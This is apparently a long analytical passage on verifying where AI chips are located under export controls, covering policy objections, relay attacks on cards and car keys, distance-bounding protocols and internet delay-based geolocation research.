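The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes the fullest case that location checks would make the chips they protect less secure. Chipmakers would sell the same chips at home and to allies, so anyone who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to locate chips in government, military and infrastructure systems, or use the flaw to disrupt those systems. Old chips could keep the flaw long after the rules had changed. Hoefer similarly worries that a worldwide record of chip locations could reveal sensitive sites.

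Remote shutdown alarms the group most. The Senate's version of the bill would have had officials study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, and the group sees this as a path to a kill switch. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia published in August 2025, makes the same case and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. A control that can disable many machines is a single point of failure, and Nvidia called it a gift to hackers.

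Both Nvidia and the policy group cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. A researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The precedent applies better to a mechanism that prevents unauthorized use of a chip than to one that detects it. Clipper's access mechanism exposed the contents of private communications, whereas a timed reply reveals a chip's identity and its rough distance from a server.

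Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports verification, makes the same distinction. He told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", while remote shutdown could create new vulnerabilities. This slightly understates the risk of verification, since the landmark servers and any central registry would be attractive targets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds better to the privacy objection. Chip operators already track each GPU's power use and temperature, and power patterns can reveal when a company is training a model, which is more sensitive than the country where the GPU is located.

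Nvidia's own conduct also narrows the objection. Its 2025 post approved of monitoring software only with the user's "knowledge and consent". A rental company that must now install Fleet Intelligence knows about it but consents less freely. Because the agent can only read data, this requirement doesn't weaken Nvidia's case against kill switches.

### Trade: China's complaint and foreign buyers

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025), and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, reported that the regulator had pointed to American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions. The regulator also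 said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

The summons came at an awkward time for Nvidia, only weeks after Washington had reversed a restriction on H20 sales. Days later, a senior US official confirmed that the government was exploring better location tracking for chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). A proposal in Congress had been enough to cause trouble with a customer's government before any law required location tracking. The Chinese regulator also treated the technology as mature, although the American industry would call it potentially infeasible seven months later.

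CSIS expects the damage to spread beyond China. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or walked back purchases of the F-35 fighter, partly because they feared the United States could control it through its software. CSIS thinks chip buyers could likewise turn to suppliers in Europe or Israel. Tom's Hardware adds that other governments might impose tracking requirements of their own in return. According to CSIS, American chipmakers worry more about these strategic risks than about the technical cost.

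Supporters reply that verification would let the United States sell more chips to countries it only partly trusts. Whether those sales would outweigh the ones lost depends on whether those countries can buy comparable chips elsewhere, and on whether they would mind a check more than a ban. The trade objection doesn't affect whether a state could beat the check, since foreign buyers might resent a perfect mechanism even more than one that can be beaten.

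### The owner as adversary

Location attestation has to protect the device key and the measurement from the device's owner, whereas most security technology protects the owner from outsiders. A state that obtains diverted chips can keep them in a building it controls, where its engineers are free to open and study them, and can destroy some to learn how the others work.

The first risk from physical access is to the device key. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test-equipment company, told Semiconductor Engineering that somebody might extract the identifying secrets from a discarded chip and use them to give another processor "an entirely different life". CSIS found a related gap in the bill, which did not specify how to verify location if an attacker had compromised a chip's trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that should keep its secrets even from the computer's owner.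 The bill also did not specify what should happen to users who submitted forged data.

The holder also controls the local network. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware, described a chip that works out its position by timing replies from several well-known servers. In a private data centre, the holder could impersonate all of those servers, and the chip would wrongly calculate that it was five milliseconds from one of them. Best proposes that the chip authenticate the servers cryptographically. He thinks a chip with that protection could determine "to a limited degree" that it was in North America rather than north-east Asia.

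Critics sometimes overstate what control of a network can do. Hoefer says proxies can reroute simple location pings, and CSIS reports the argument that virtual private networks, proxies and artificial delays can defeat distance estimates, especially when a state runs the infrastructure. These methods disguise an internet address well, but they don't help against a landmark server that times signed replies, because they only add delay. Unusually fast private lines are a more serious worry.

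The holder also has the advantage of time. The chipmaker has to finish its design before the first sale, while attackers can start afterwards and keep trying for as long as the chips are useful. Chips of one model share a design, so a flaw that takes years to find in one may be exploitable in all the others. A firmware update may not help, because the holder can keep a diverted chip offline and never install the update. One success could justify the money and chips the state lost in a hundred failed attempts.

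Supporters have a partial answer to the "once per design" argument. It applies to flaws in shared firmware or circuitry, but each chip has its own device key, so stealing one key lets the thief impersonate only that chip. An alarm can also shift the odds against the smuggler, who then has to prevent every chip in a shipment from exposing the others.

Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, who co-founded the security company Caspia Technologies, proposes having neighbouring machines regularly confirm that the others are still nearby, so a thief would have to move the whole group together. This could expose a dealer who sells a few servers from a large installation, but it would do little against a state that diverts an entire cluster.

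The argument from ownership is persuasive about who has the advantage, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage is. No published attack on an AI chip's location check supplies that measurement. Older systems have faced comparable attacks, and their record bears on the five questions that divide the two sides:

1. Does timing stop relays? Supporters rely on the speed of light, which no relay can beat. Sceptics answer that real networks are so irregular that a verifier must allow for a lot of delay, and a distant chip might fit within the allowance.
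2. Can a verifier trust satellite positions? Semiconductor Engineering lists satellite positioning among the main approaches, while IAPS advises against relying on it alone when the holder has a reason to cheat.
3. What can a dishonest holder get away with? Supporters expect signed replies and inspections to leave few options. Sceptics think that control of the building, the host computer and the network leaves plenty.
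4. Does the key stay in the chip? Petrie considers it very hard to remove, whereas Bron can imagine a well-equipped laboratory recovering it.
5. What does evasion cost a state? A high cost for every chip would still limit how many a state could use. A single large cost for each design would matter much less, because the state could spread it over thousands of chips.

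## Relay attacks on payment cards and car keys, and which defences held

Researchers have spent more than twenty years testing whether timing can stop relay attacks, mostly on payment cards and car keys. The attack is older. In 1976 the mathematician John Conway explained how someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could play two grandmasters by post and either beat one or draw with both. The novice passes each grandmaster's moves on to the other.

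In 1987 Desmedt and colleagues showed that the same trick would work against a payment protocol, an attack that became known as "mafia fraud". For example, a customer pays for lunch in a restaurant where the waiter has rigged the card terminal. The waiter's accomplice is in a jeweller's shop with a fake card, and they relay messages between the jeweller's terminal and the customer's real card. The customer thinks she is paying for lunch while her card pays for a ring worth a hundred times as much.

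### Payment cards

Contactless cards made the attack easier, because the victim no longer has to put a card into a machine. Hancke (2005), in *A Practical Relay Attack on ISO 14443 Proximity Cards*, relayed messages over up to 50 metres between a reader and a common type of contactless card that normally works within about 10 centimetres. The equipment cost well under £100. It added a delay of 15 to 20 microseconds, but the reader worked as usual, since the delay was well within the five seconds that the technical standard lets a card request for a reply.

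In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) attacked the chip-and-PIN cards used in Britain. With the consent of a shopkeeper and a cardholder, they completed a purchase at a shop's live terminal by relaying its messages to the real card. They also tested a handheld reader of the kind banks give to online customers. Transactions still completed reliably when they added three seconds between request and response, long enough for a radio signal to reach the Moon and come back.

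At the time, the UK payments association knew of no criminals who had used relays against these cards. Drimer and Murdoch thought thieves had easier methods, such as intercepting cards in the post, and would turn to harder ones as banks blocked the easy ones. Reports of criminals relaying contactless cards through phones appeared from 2024. Coppola, Camurati and colleagues (2024) explain in *PURE* why phones make this fraud more attractive. A phone can now act as a shop's payment terminal, so a criminal no longer has to build a convincing fake. Payment systems also generally treat an unlocked phone as proof that its owner approved the payment, which can lift the usual limit on contactless spending.

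### Car keys, and phones that act as keys

Many cars unlock and start when the key is nearby, without the driver pressing a button on it. Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011), in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, tested ten of these systems from eight manufacturers, nine in cars and one add-on in the laboratory. All ten were vulnerable. The researchers opened and started cars while the key was up to 50 metres away and out of sight, and with some models they could activate a key in somebody's pocket from 8 metres. The designers had assumed that a key within radio range must be close to the car, but a relay extends that range.

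One successful relay was enough to drive the car away. None of the cars stopped its engine after losing contact with the key, because stopping in traffic is dangerous. A location check on an AI chip could be stricter, because the verifier can repeat it every day. A smuggler would then have to keep up the deception for as long as the chip was in use.

Tesla's Model 3 lets a phone serve as the key. The car estimates the phone's distance from its Bluetooth signal strength and response time. In *Technical Advisory*, a report from the security company NCC Group, Khan (2022) describes using a relay to unlock and operate the car while the phone was about 25 metres away, on the top floor of a house with the car in the garage below. The relay added as little as 8 milliseconds, which is within the normal variation for Bluetooth devices, and it still worked after Khan added another 80 milliseconds.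 Khan thought this margin should be enough for a relay over the internet but did not try one. Tesla replied that relay attacks were a known limitation of the system.

### What a microsecond is worth

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. A relayed exchange has to go out and come back, so each microsecond of slack in a time limit allows a relay of up to 150 metres. The table applies this to the systems above. Its distances are upper limits because real relay equipment adds some delay.

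| System | Extra delay tolerated | Distance this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless card reader (2005) | At least 15 to 20 microseconds | About 2 to 3 km |
| Handheld chip-and-PIN reader (2007) | At least 3 seconds | 450,000 km |
| Strictest car measured (2011) | 35 microseconds | About 5 km |
| Most lenient car measured (2011) | 10 to 20 milliseconds | 1,500 to 3,000 km |
| Tesla Model 3 (2022) | At least 80 milliseconds | 12,000 km |

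Francillon and colleagues found that genuine keys' reply times varied. The difference between a key's fastest and slowest replies ranged from 11 to 436 microseconds, depending on the model. Most manufacturers seemed to have set the time limit for a reply at 20 to 50 times this difference, probably so that the car would never lock out its owner.

A 30-metre relay delayed the message from car to key by only about 0.12 microseconds. Even the most consistent key's reply time varied by about 90 times as much. A better limit on reply time would not have detected the relay, because its delay was too small to notice among the ordinary variation. The manufacturers needed keys whose reply times hardly varied.

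### Distance bounding, step by step

A contactless card may need several milliseconds to compute a cryptographic answer, but a useful distance limit can tolerate variations of only tens of nanoseconds. Distance bounding deals with this by moving the computation out of the timed part, which consists only of single bits. Beth and Desmedt suggested timing the exchange in 1990, and Brands and Chaum published the first concrete protocol in 1993. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, describe how it works before they propose a simpler one:

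1. The reader and the card each generate a random string of *n* bits. The reader's bits are the challenges and the card's bits are the replies.
2. The reader sends one challenge bit. The card immediately sends back its next reply bit, and the reader measures how long this took.
3. They repeat this until they have used all *n* bits.
4. The card signs both strings with its secret key. The reader checks the signature and confirms that every reply arrived in time.

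If the real card is in another city, its replies will arrive too late. The attacker therefore has to collect them in advance, by guessing the reader's challenges and sending the guesses to the card. The card signs the challenges it received, and the reader accepts the signature only if every guess was right. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of being right, so the chance of passing 32 rounds is (1/2)³², or about one in 4.3 billion.

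Hancke and Kuhn wanted a protocol that would suit cheap cards with no battery and cope with a noisy radio channel. Theirs has no signature at the end:

1. The reader sends the card a nonce.
2. The reader and the card share a secret key. Each uses the key and the nonce to compute the same two strings of *n* bits.
3. The reader sends a random challenge bit. The card immediately replies with the next bit of one string if the challenge is 0, or of the other string if it is 1. It discards the bit it did not use.
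4. After *n* rounds, the reader checks that every reply was correct and arrived in time.

The card finishes its slow computation before the timing starts, and afterwards only has to look up one bit at a time. An attacker can again question the card early with guessed challenges. Half the time the guess is right and the attacker obtains the correct reply. When the guess is wrong, the card has discarded the bit that the reader will ask for, so the attacker has to guess the reply too, with another one-in-two chance. The chance of passing one round is therefore

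1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and the chance of passing 32 rounds is (3/4)³², or about one in 10,000. That is much weaker than one in 4.3 billion, but extra rounds cost little. About 77 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol give the same protection as 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's.

Drimer and Murdoch built what they believed was the first working implementation of a distance-bounding protocol, adapting Hancke and Kuhn's design for chip-and-PIN cards. It used 64 rounds, which gives an attacker who guesses the responses about a one in 100 million chance of passing. They calculated that an attacker with perfect equipment who exploited every weakness they had considered would have to be within about 6 metres of the terminal, whereas with the existing handheld reader the attacker could have been farther away than the Moon.

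Contactless cards were harder to protect, because their ordinary radio signals change too slowly for precise timing. Hancke and Kuhn estimate the smallest distance a radio link can resolve by dividing the speed of light by the link's bandwidth. For a typical contactless card, with a bandwidth of about 300 kilohertz, this gives roughly a kilometre. They therefore proposed ultra-wideband radio, which sends much shorter pulses. A software update cannot add ultra-wideband to a card or reader that lacks the radio hardware for it.

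AI chips don't need such precision, but they could benefit from the same design. If the chip answered a quick challenge first and signed afterwards, as in Brands and Chaum's protocol, the landmark server wouldn't have to allow for the uncertain time that signing takes.

### Outside relays, lying holders and accomplices

The probabilities above are for an outside relay, in which the card and its owner are honest and a stranger passes messages between the card and the reader. A dishonest owner could also attack in other ways.

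In distance fraud, the holder of a genuine device acts alone, replying from far away before the reader's challenges arrive so that the device seems closer than it is. The basic version of Brands and Chaum's protocol doesn't prevent this, because the reply bits don't depend on the challenges. In their version for readers that don't trust the holder, the card first commits to a random string by sending a digital fingerprint that fixes the string without revealing it. The card then combines each bit of the string with the matching challenge to produce the reply, so anyone who replies early has to guess. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, a holder who could read both strings would know the right reply in about half the rounds, where the two bits are the same, and could guess in the rest. The chance of passing a round early is again three in four.

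Several protocol designers overlooked the possibility that the holder might be dishonest. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) showed that protocols published by three other teams between 2003 and 2006 were vulnerable to a holder who sent guessed replies early. It also warned that a communication channel designed without considering delay can make a theoretically secure protocol insecure in practice.

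Timing doesn't help if the holder has an accomplice near the reader. The holder can give the accomplice everything needed to answer, so the replies do come from nearby. This is called terrorist fraud. Hancke and Kuhn say that neither version of Brands and Chaum's protocol prevents it, and they assume that it won't happen in their own.

Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues point out in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments* that a rogue reader trivially breaks the usual protection, because the reader measures the time. Chothia et al. had earlier proposed adding a secure hardware module to the reader to address this. Coppola and colleagues leave dishonest merchants out of their analysis because payments are traceable and cardholders would press charges. That is reasonable for shopkeepers, but a government that ran or had taken over a landmark server would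 have little fear of prosecution.

A smuggler who owns an AI chip can commit distance fraud only if the chip is not tamper-resistant. If they cannot read or change what is inside the chip, they cannot make it reply early or give its secrets to an accomplice. They can only relay its messages, as a stranger might relay those of a bank card, and distance bounding works well against that. If the smuggler can extract the device key, however, they can carry out the kind of attack that uses an accomplice.

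### Defences that failed in principle

Signal strength was among the first proposed defences, and cars relied on it. The car's signal to the key was deliberately weak so that only a nearby key would receive it. Francillon and colleagues consider this protection very weak, because an attacker can reproduce the signal at whatever strength the key or car requires. More elaborate measurements of the signal's shape have the same weakness, because a good relay can copy any property of a signal except its time of arrival.

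Setting stricter time limits on existing equipment makes relay attacks harder but doesn't reliably stop them. Drimer and Murdoch noted that a chip-and-PIN card's calculation could take about 100 milliseconds. If an attacker made the card run 1% faster, the millisecond saved would be enough for a signal to travel 300 kilometres, or 150 kilometres each way. They still thought banks should be ready to tighten the limits, because doing so without warning would force criminals to redesign their equipment. Tesla's limit failed for a similar reason. The car checked the phone's response time but had to allow for normal Bluetooth delays, and Khan's relay was fast enough to stay within that allowance.

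Visa proposed a defence that relied on data from a lower layer of the radio exchange rather than on timing. It tied each payment to that data, assuming that a relay attacker could not easily tamper with the layer. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, defeated it with standard phones, one of them modified to remove the usual restrictions on its software. Visa replied that the proposal protected against relays that used unmodified phones. That protection may be worthwhile against casual thieves, but a state laboratory could easily modify a phone.

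### Relay protection in the card standard

Mastercard's defence uses timing. It is part of the EMV card payment standard and grew out of an academic proposal called PaySafe. The reader sends the card a random number and times the card's reply, which contains another random number generated by the card. The reader then checks whether that time is within the range the card has declared to be normal. If the time is outside this range, the reader tries again, and after three failures it rejects the payment.

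Tests of this protocol gave mixed results. Boureanu and colleagues built the first implementation and found it practical for stopping relays of the size demonstrated until then. Radu and colleagues then found that a test card's reply time varied with its distance from the reader. Customers hold their cards at different distances and angles, and the test card's timing varied enough that a relayed card in the best position could reply as quickly as a genuine card in the worst. Other cards might have more regular timing, but relays were also getting faster.

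Radu and colleagues proposed moving the timed exchange to a lower protocol layer, where the card has less processing to do and so replies faster and more consistently. *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, the designers' own account, reports that Mastercard and EMVCo, which maintains the EMV payment standard, have accepted this version and that it is being added to the international standard for contactless cards.

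The improved protocol may still miss some relays. Coppola and colleagues distinguish relays that decode each message before sending it on from relays that forward the raw radio signal. Decoding adds a delay that a card reader may detect, but forwarding the raw signal adds almost no delay beyond the signal's travel time. They estimate that Mastercard's original protocol could miss a raw-signal relay over about 100 kilometres, and that the improved version could miss one over a distance on the order of a kilometre.

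An error of 100 kilometres makes the original protocol useless for deciding whether a card is at the till, but it would be acceptable for export controls, since Singapore is more than 2,000 kilometres from Shenzhen. Timing has a poor record on cards and keys largely because it has to distinguish centimetres from metres. Location checks on chips don't need that precision, but they have to cope with irregular delays on the network between chip and server, a problem cards and keys don't have.

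### Why the card defence took so long

*Distance bounding against smartcard relay attacks*, a 2007 Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about Drimer and Murdoch's work, said the risk from relays would be "negligible" if the banking industry adopted their design. Mastercard's protocol entered the EMV specifications in 2016. Six years later, Radu and colleagues knew of no commercial reader or customer's card that used it. *SoK: Attacks on Modern Card Payments* (2025), a survey of card fraud techniques, still listed "No Relay Protection" among the general flaws of contactless EMV payments. For most of this period, distance bounding didn't protect cards because the industry hadn't installed it, so the lack of protection isn't evidence that the method fails.

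Drimer and Murdoch had foreseen that banks might have little incentive to adopt the defence. Banks would have had to pay for new cards and terminals, but under British practice at the time, customers were liable for fraudulent payments verified with their PIN. A bank could also keep accepting payments without the new protection, since its customers carried the risk. Location checks on chips raise a similar problem, because the chipmaker would pay for a stronger check while the harm from diversion would fall mainly on the government that imposed the export controls.

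Two companies can also each leave a defence to the other, as Apple and Visa did with Apple Pay. Apple lets travellers pay at ticket barriers without unlocking their phones. Radu and colleagues found that a relay could make a locked iPhone with a Visa card pay an ordinary shop reader, and they tested amounts up to £1,000. Apple suggested that Visa should improve its fraud checks, and Visa suggested that Apple should change Apple Pay. Either change would have limited the damage, but neither company had made one when Radu and colleagues published their paper.

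Samsung's version allowed a locked phone to make only zero-value payments, and the transport operator charged for the journey later. A thief could still relay the phone to a ticket barrier but not to a shop, so the design limited losses without detecting or preventing the relay. Limits of this kind are harder to apply to chips, because a diverted chip is valuable to its new owner even if it never passes another check.

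### Keys that go to sleep

Some car keys now contain motion sensors that switch off the radio when the key has been still for a while. A relay attack needs the key to respond, so even a perfect relay fails while the radio is off. Khan recommended a similar measure for phones, which would stop acting as keys after lying still for more than a minute.

Sleeping keys protect a driver who leaves them on a table at home, a situation that Francillon and colleagues exploited in their tests. They don't protect a driver who has just parked and is walking away with the key in a pocket. The researchers described that case too, with attackers waiting at the exit of an underground car park. Sleeping keys therefore reduce the opportunities for theft but don't make a relay any easier to detect.

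Car owners can also keep the key in a metal-lined case, remove its battery, or set the car to require a PIN before it will drive. These all depend on an owner who wants to prevent the attack. A dishonest chip owner would want the attack to succeed, so none of these measures has a useful equivalent in export control.

### Ultra-wideband and Ghost Peak

Khan recommended that future cars measure a signal's time of flight, for instance with ultra-wideband radio. Hancke and Kuhn had recommended something similar for cards in 2005. Ultra-wideband's very short pulses let two devices measure the distance between them to within about 10 centimetres, and many recent phones and cars already have the necessary radios.

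*Ghost Peak* (2021) describes the first over-the-air attack on one mode of the ultra-wideband standard, high-rate pulse repetition frequency (HRP). The researchers tested pairs of Apple's U1 chips, found in iPhones and AirTags, and U1 chips paired with chips from NXP and Qorvo. They made devices that were 12 metres apart measure a distance of zero, without knowing any of the secret keys. The attack succeeded in at most 4% of attempts. At a 4% success rate, a thief who can keep trying needs 25 attempts on average to succeed once.

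The weakness comes from a compromise between security and reliability. A direct signal may be faint, for example when a person is in the way, so a receiver that required a strong, clear signal would often fail to measure the distance. Makers therefore tend to design receivers to accept signals that are weaker or less clear, and an attacker can exploit this to make a signal seem to arrive early.

Coppola and colleagues avoided this compromise in a system for phone payments. Because the phone and payment terminal are close together, the signal is strong and the receiver can be strict. They calculate that this reduces Ghost Peak's chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. Their prototype detected relays longer than about 50 centimetres and added 41 milliseconds to a payment that takes about 630. The system also binds the distance measurement to the particular card and payment,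 so an attacker cannot combine a genuine measurement with a different transaction.

The defence works only if both the phone and the terminal have ultra-wideband radios. If either doesn't, they fall back to the existing protocol, so plastic cards remain unprotected. The phone's indication that it supports the system is protected against tampering, so an attacker cannot pass off a newer phone as an older one.

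Researchers have proposed other fixes for Ghost Peak, such as randomly varying when the devices send their signals, which would not require changes to the standard. They have also found new attacks, including one that manipulates how ultra-wideband chips correct for differences in speed between two devices' clocks. In badly configured systems, this can shorten the measured distance by dozens of metres.

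These attacks are serious for cars, where an error of a few metres can unlock the door, but they would not affect a check on which country a chip is in. They also do not invalidate the arithmetic of distance bounding. Ghost Peak and the clock attacks changed the arrival time that a receiver measured, without guessing the secret bits or sending anything faster than light.

*SoK: Stealing Cars Since Remote Keyless Entry Introduction* (2025), a survey of attacks on keyless cars, still lists relay attacks among the old problems for which the industry needs viable solutions. Ultra-wideband ranging requires a suitable radio in both the car and the key, so most older cars will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

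## Whether timing can place a chip over the internet

A location check for keeping chips out of China can tolerate far larger errors than one for a payment card or a car key. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds at most 150 kilometres to the possible distance, and Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen. But the reply crosses the public internet and often takes several times longer than the distance requires.

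### Where the extra milliseconds come from

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in glass fibre, but detours and queues slow internet traffic well below either speed. Network operators may, for instance, route traffic through a distant city because they have a commercial agreement there. According to an implementation outline from IAPS, most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's CPU has to pass the challenge to the GPU, which then needs time to sign it.

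Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015), in *CPV*, cite four ninths of the speed of light as a common approximation for the speed of internet traffic. Speeds on individual routes vary widely. Two of the servers they used were about 950 kilometres apart, a distance a signal would cover in less than 5 milliseconds by straight fibre, but messages typically took 16 milliseconds in one direction and 30 in the other. In 13% of the pairs they measured, the faster direction took less than half as long as the slower one.

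A verifier can remove some of this noise by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply. Congestion always adds time, so the fastest reply is the closest to the physical minimum. Kohls and Diaz (2021) sent 200 probes per measurement in *VerLoc*, while IAPS's outline suggests about 20. Repetition doesn't help with a permanent detour or a slow signature, because these delay every reply.

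### From milliseconds to kilometres

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply 3 milliseconds after sending its challenge. The signal had at most 1.5 milliseconds for each leg of the journey, so the chip is within 450 kilometres if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 300 kilometres if it travelled at the speed of light in fibre. Both limits are conservative because they count the whole 3 milliseconds as travel time.

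The same arithmetic gives the earliest moment at which a reply could arrive from a given distance.

| Distance from landmark | Earliest reply at vacuum speed | Earliest reply by straight fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.33 ms | 0.5 ms |
| 150 km | 1 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 450 km | 3 ms | 4.5 ms |
| 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |

A chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to the Singapore landmark in under 17 milliseconds. A careful verifier would base the limit on the nearest part of China, the island province of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. That lowers the limit to 13 milliseconds. A chip that is actually in Singapore should respond well within that limit, even with a mediocre connection and a slow signature.

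If the forbidden border is only 150 kilometres from the landmark, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait, the limit falls to 1 millisecond. The travel time, router delays and signing time must all fit within that limit. If the chip takes longer than a millisecond to sign, it will fail the check even when it is in the same room as the landmark. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from North Korea, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply within a third of a millisecond.

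Kohls and Diaz use fibre speed as their upper limit because they expect internet traffic to go no faster. That is reasonable for ordinary servers but not for a state's. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list satellite connections and private lines among the ways a reply could arrive sooner than a verifier expects. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so one could travel 400 kilometres and back in 2.7 milliseconds. If a reply took 3 milliseconds, the chip could therefore be outside the 300-kilometre limit calculated from fibre speed, but not outside the 450-kilometre limit calculated from vacuum speed. Using vacuum speed makes every limit 50% larger, but no faster cable or radio link can invalidate it.

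### Why added delay cannot bring a chip closer

A relay next to the Singapore landmark would receive the challenge almost at once, but as long as the device key stays in the chip, it would still have to wait for an answer from Shenzhen. That holds only if the timed reply itself depends on the key, since any machine along the route could answer an ordinary ping. Kohls and Diaz suggest that the two sides agree on a shared secret beforehand. The machine then replies with a short digital fingerprint of the secret and the nonce, which it can normally compute much faster than a signature. For an AI chip, the secret would have to stay inside the GPU. If the server's ordinary processor held it, the timing would show only where that processor was.

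A holder who delays replies only enlarges the circle in which the chip might be. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip as being in a restricted location unless the measurements rule that out. This rule is workable for triggering an alarm if the first response is to measure again. But if the landmark is honest and the key is still in the chip, one reply in under 13 milliseconds shows that the chip was not in China at that moment, no matter how many earlier replies were slow.

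### How accurately timing has placed honest machines

Kohls and Diaz designed VerLoc for networks of independently run servers, such as Nym, which protects users' anonymity by passing their traffic through several servers. Each server times its exchanges with a random selection of the others. VerLoc guesses the server's position, then adjusts the guess until the distances to the other servers match the measured delays as closely as possible.

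In a simulation of 1,000 servers across fifteen European countries, VerLoc had a median error of 103 kilometres and identified the correct country 92% of the time. Kohls and Diaz then tried a prototype on 943 real servers in Europe. The median error fell to 60 kilometres, but the average was 178 kilometres because a minority of the estimates were far off. Some of those errors may be due to operators reporting the wrong locations, since the estimates were checked against what operators reported.

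The 92% figure understates how useful the method would be for export control. Mistakes were most likely between small neighbouring countries, and confusing Belgium with the Netherlands doesn't matter to a regulator looking for chips in China. But the regulator needs to know how far the chip could be from its declared location, and a best guess doesn't provide that.

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far a machine could be from its claimed location. Its servers first measure the delays between one another, and use the results to estimate the greatest distance that each delay could represent. Suppose a server is 300 kilometres from a machine's claimed location, and the measured delay allows at most 400. The machine could then be up to 100 kilometres beyond the claimed location, or up to 700 kilometres from it on the far side of the server. The system therefore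 combines measurements from several directions.

With 450 servers taking measurements in BFT-PoLoc, the greatest possible error was under 100 kilometres for about 45% of honest machines and under 1,000 kilometres for about 95%. IAPS's outline describes the precision of VerLoc and BFT-PoLoc as around 100 kilometres, which is fair for VerLoc's typical server, but most machines in BFT-PoLoc had a wider margin. Even a margin of 1,000 kilometres would be good enough for a chip in Singapore, but it would be useless for one in Taiwan.

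A newer test, reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), used rented data-centre GPUs and timings from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published positions. Measurements from 168 devices placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre where it was supposed to be. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 79 kilometres at the fibre speed the paper assumed, or about 119 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum.

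For an older Nvidia V100, the nearest suitable device was farther away. Its measurement, equivalent to a reply in about 3 milliseconds, meant the V100 could be up to 298 kilometres from it, and the combined result placed the machine within 270 kilometres of its declared site. Both tests correctly rejected all eleven false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. An earlier measurement of a machine in Sofia, using only 30 reference points, had placed it within a circle of radius 3,168 kilometres and could not rule out Reykjavik. Having a reference point nearby seems to matter more than using a sophisticated calculation.

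These are the best published figures for data-centre hardware. However, the test timed the host computer's network port, and no GPU had to sign a reply. Alpay and Alpay identify the GPU separately, by a pattern of small delays when it accesses memory. That measurement is not part of the timed exchange, so the timing locates only the port, not the GPU. The hosts also had no known reason to cheat.

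### How well timing has caught false claims

Abdou and colleagues designed Client Presence Verification (CPV) to test a claimed location rather than to find an unknown one. It works as follows:

1. The verifier picks three servers that form a triangle around the claimed location.
2. Each server in turn sends the machine a signed timestamp, and the machine has to forward it to all three servers. The arrival times show how long each journey through the machine took.
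3. For each pair of servers, the verifier keeps the faster direction of travel. It uses these times to estimate the delay between the machine and each server.
4. The verifier treats the delays as lengths and compares areas. If the machine is inside the triangle, the three smaller triangles that it forms with the servers exactly fill the large one. If it is outside, their areas add up to more.
5. The verifier repeats the measurement and accepts the claim if the areas match often enough.

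Real delays often don't fit this geometry. For a typical machine, more than a quarter of the triangles that included it were impossible because one side was longer than the other two combined. CPV discards rounds that produce such triangles and counts them against the claim.

In April 2013 the team tested CPV on 80 computers in the United States and Canada, using 34 triangles that ranged from the size of Maryland to the size of Spain. CPV wrongly rejected about 12% of the 146 true location claims and wrongly accepted 7% to 9% of the 2,301 false ones. When the team left out honest machines close to the edge of a triangle, these error rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively. CPV reached the lower rates with only 10 to 20 rounds of measurement. It rejected 97% of the 1,803 false claims from machines more than 200 kilometres from their claimed locations.

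The error rates are probably optimistic. The team chose the best acceptance thresholds for each triangle using the same trials it then used to score CPV. The machines making false claims also didn't tamper with their delays.

Abdou and colleagues instead address tampering with a geometric proof. Adding delay can distort CPV's estimates so that a machine seems closer to a server than it is. In one of their examples, the machine's delays to three servers are 3, 4 and 5 milliseconds. If the machine holds back one message for 4 milliseconds, CPV calculates 1, 6 and 7, so the machine seems closer to the first server but farther from the other two. The proof shows that adding delay can never make a machine outside the triangle appear to be inside it. It assumes that delays behave like distances on a flat map, which the impossible triangles show is only roughly true.

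Kohls and Diaz simulated machines that delayed their replies and reported false times. When 50 of 1,000 servers were malicious and VerLoc had no special defence, between a third and a half of the false locations passed. They then added a check on how many of a server's measurements implied a plausible speed. A server pretending to be elsewhere can't speed up its replies to honest servers near the false location, so those replies look suspiciously slow.

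With this check, no false location passed until about 30% of the servers were malicious, and then only three did. By that point VerLoc was also rejecting 105 honest servers. This is a hard test because the malicious servers in VerLoc also help to measure each other. A network of trusted landmarks would have an advantage over VerLoc here.

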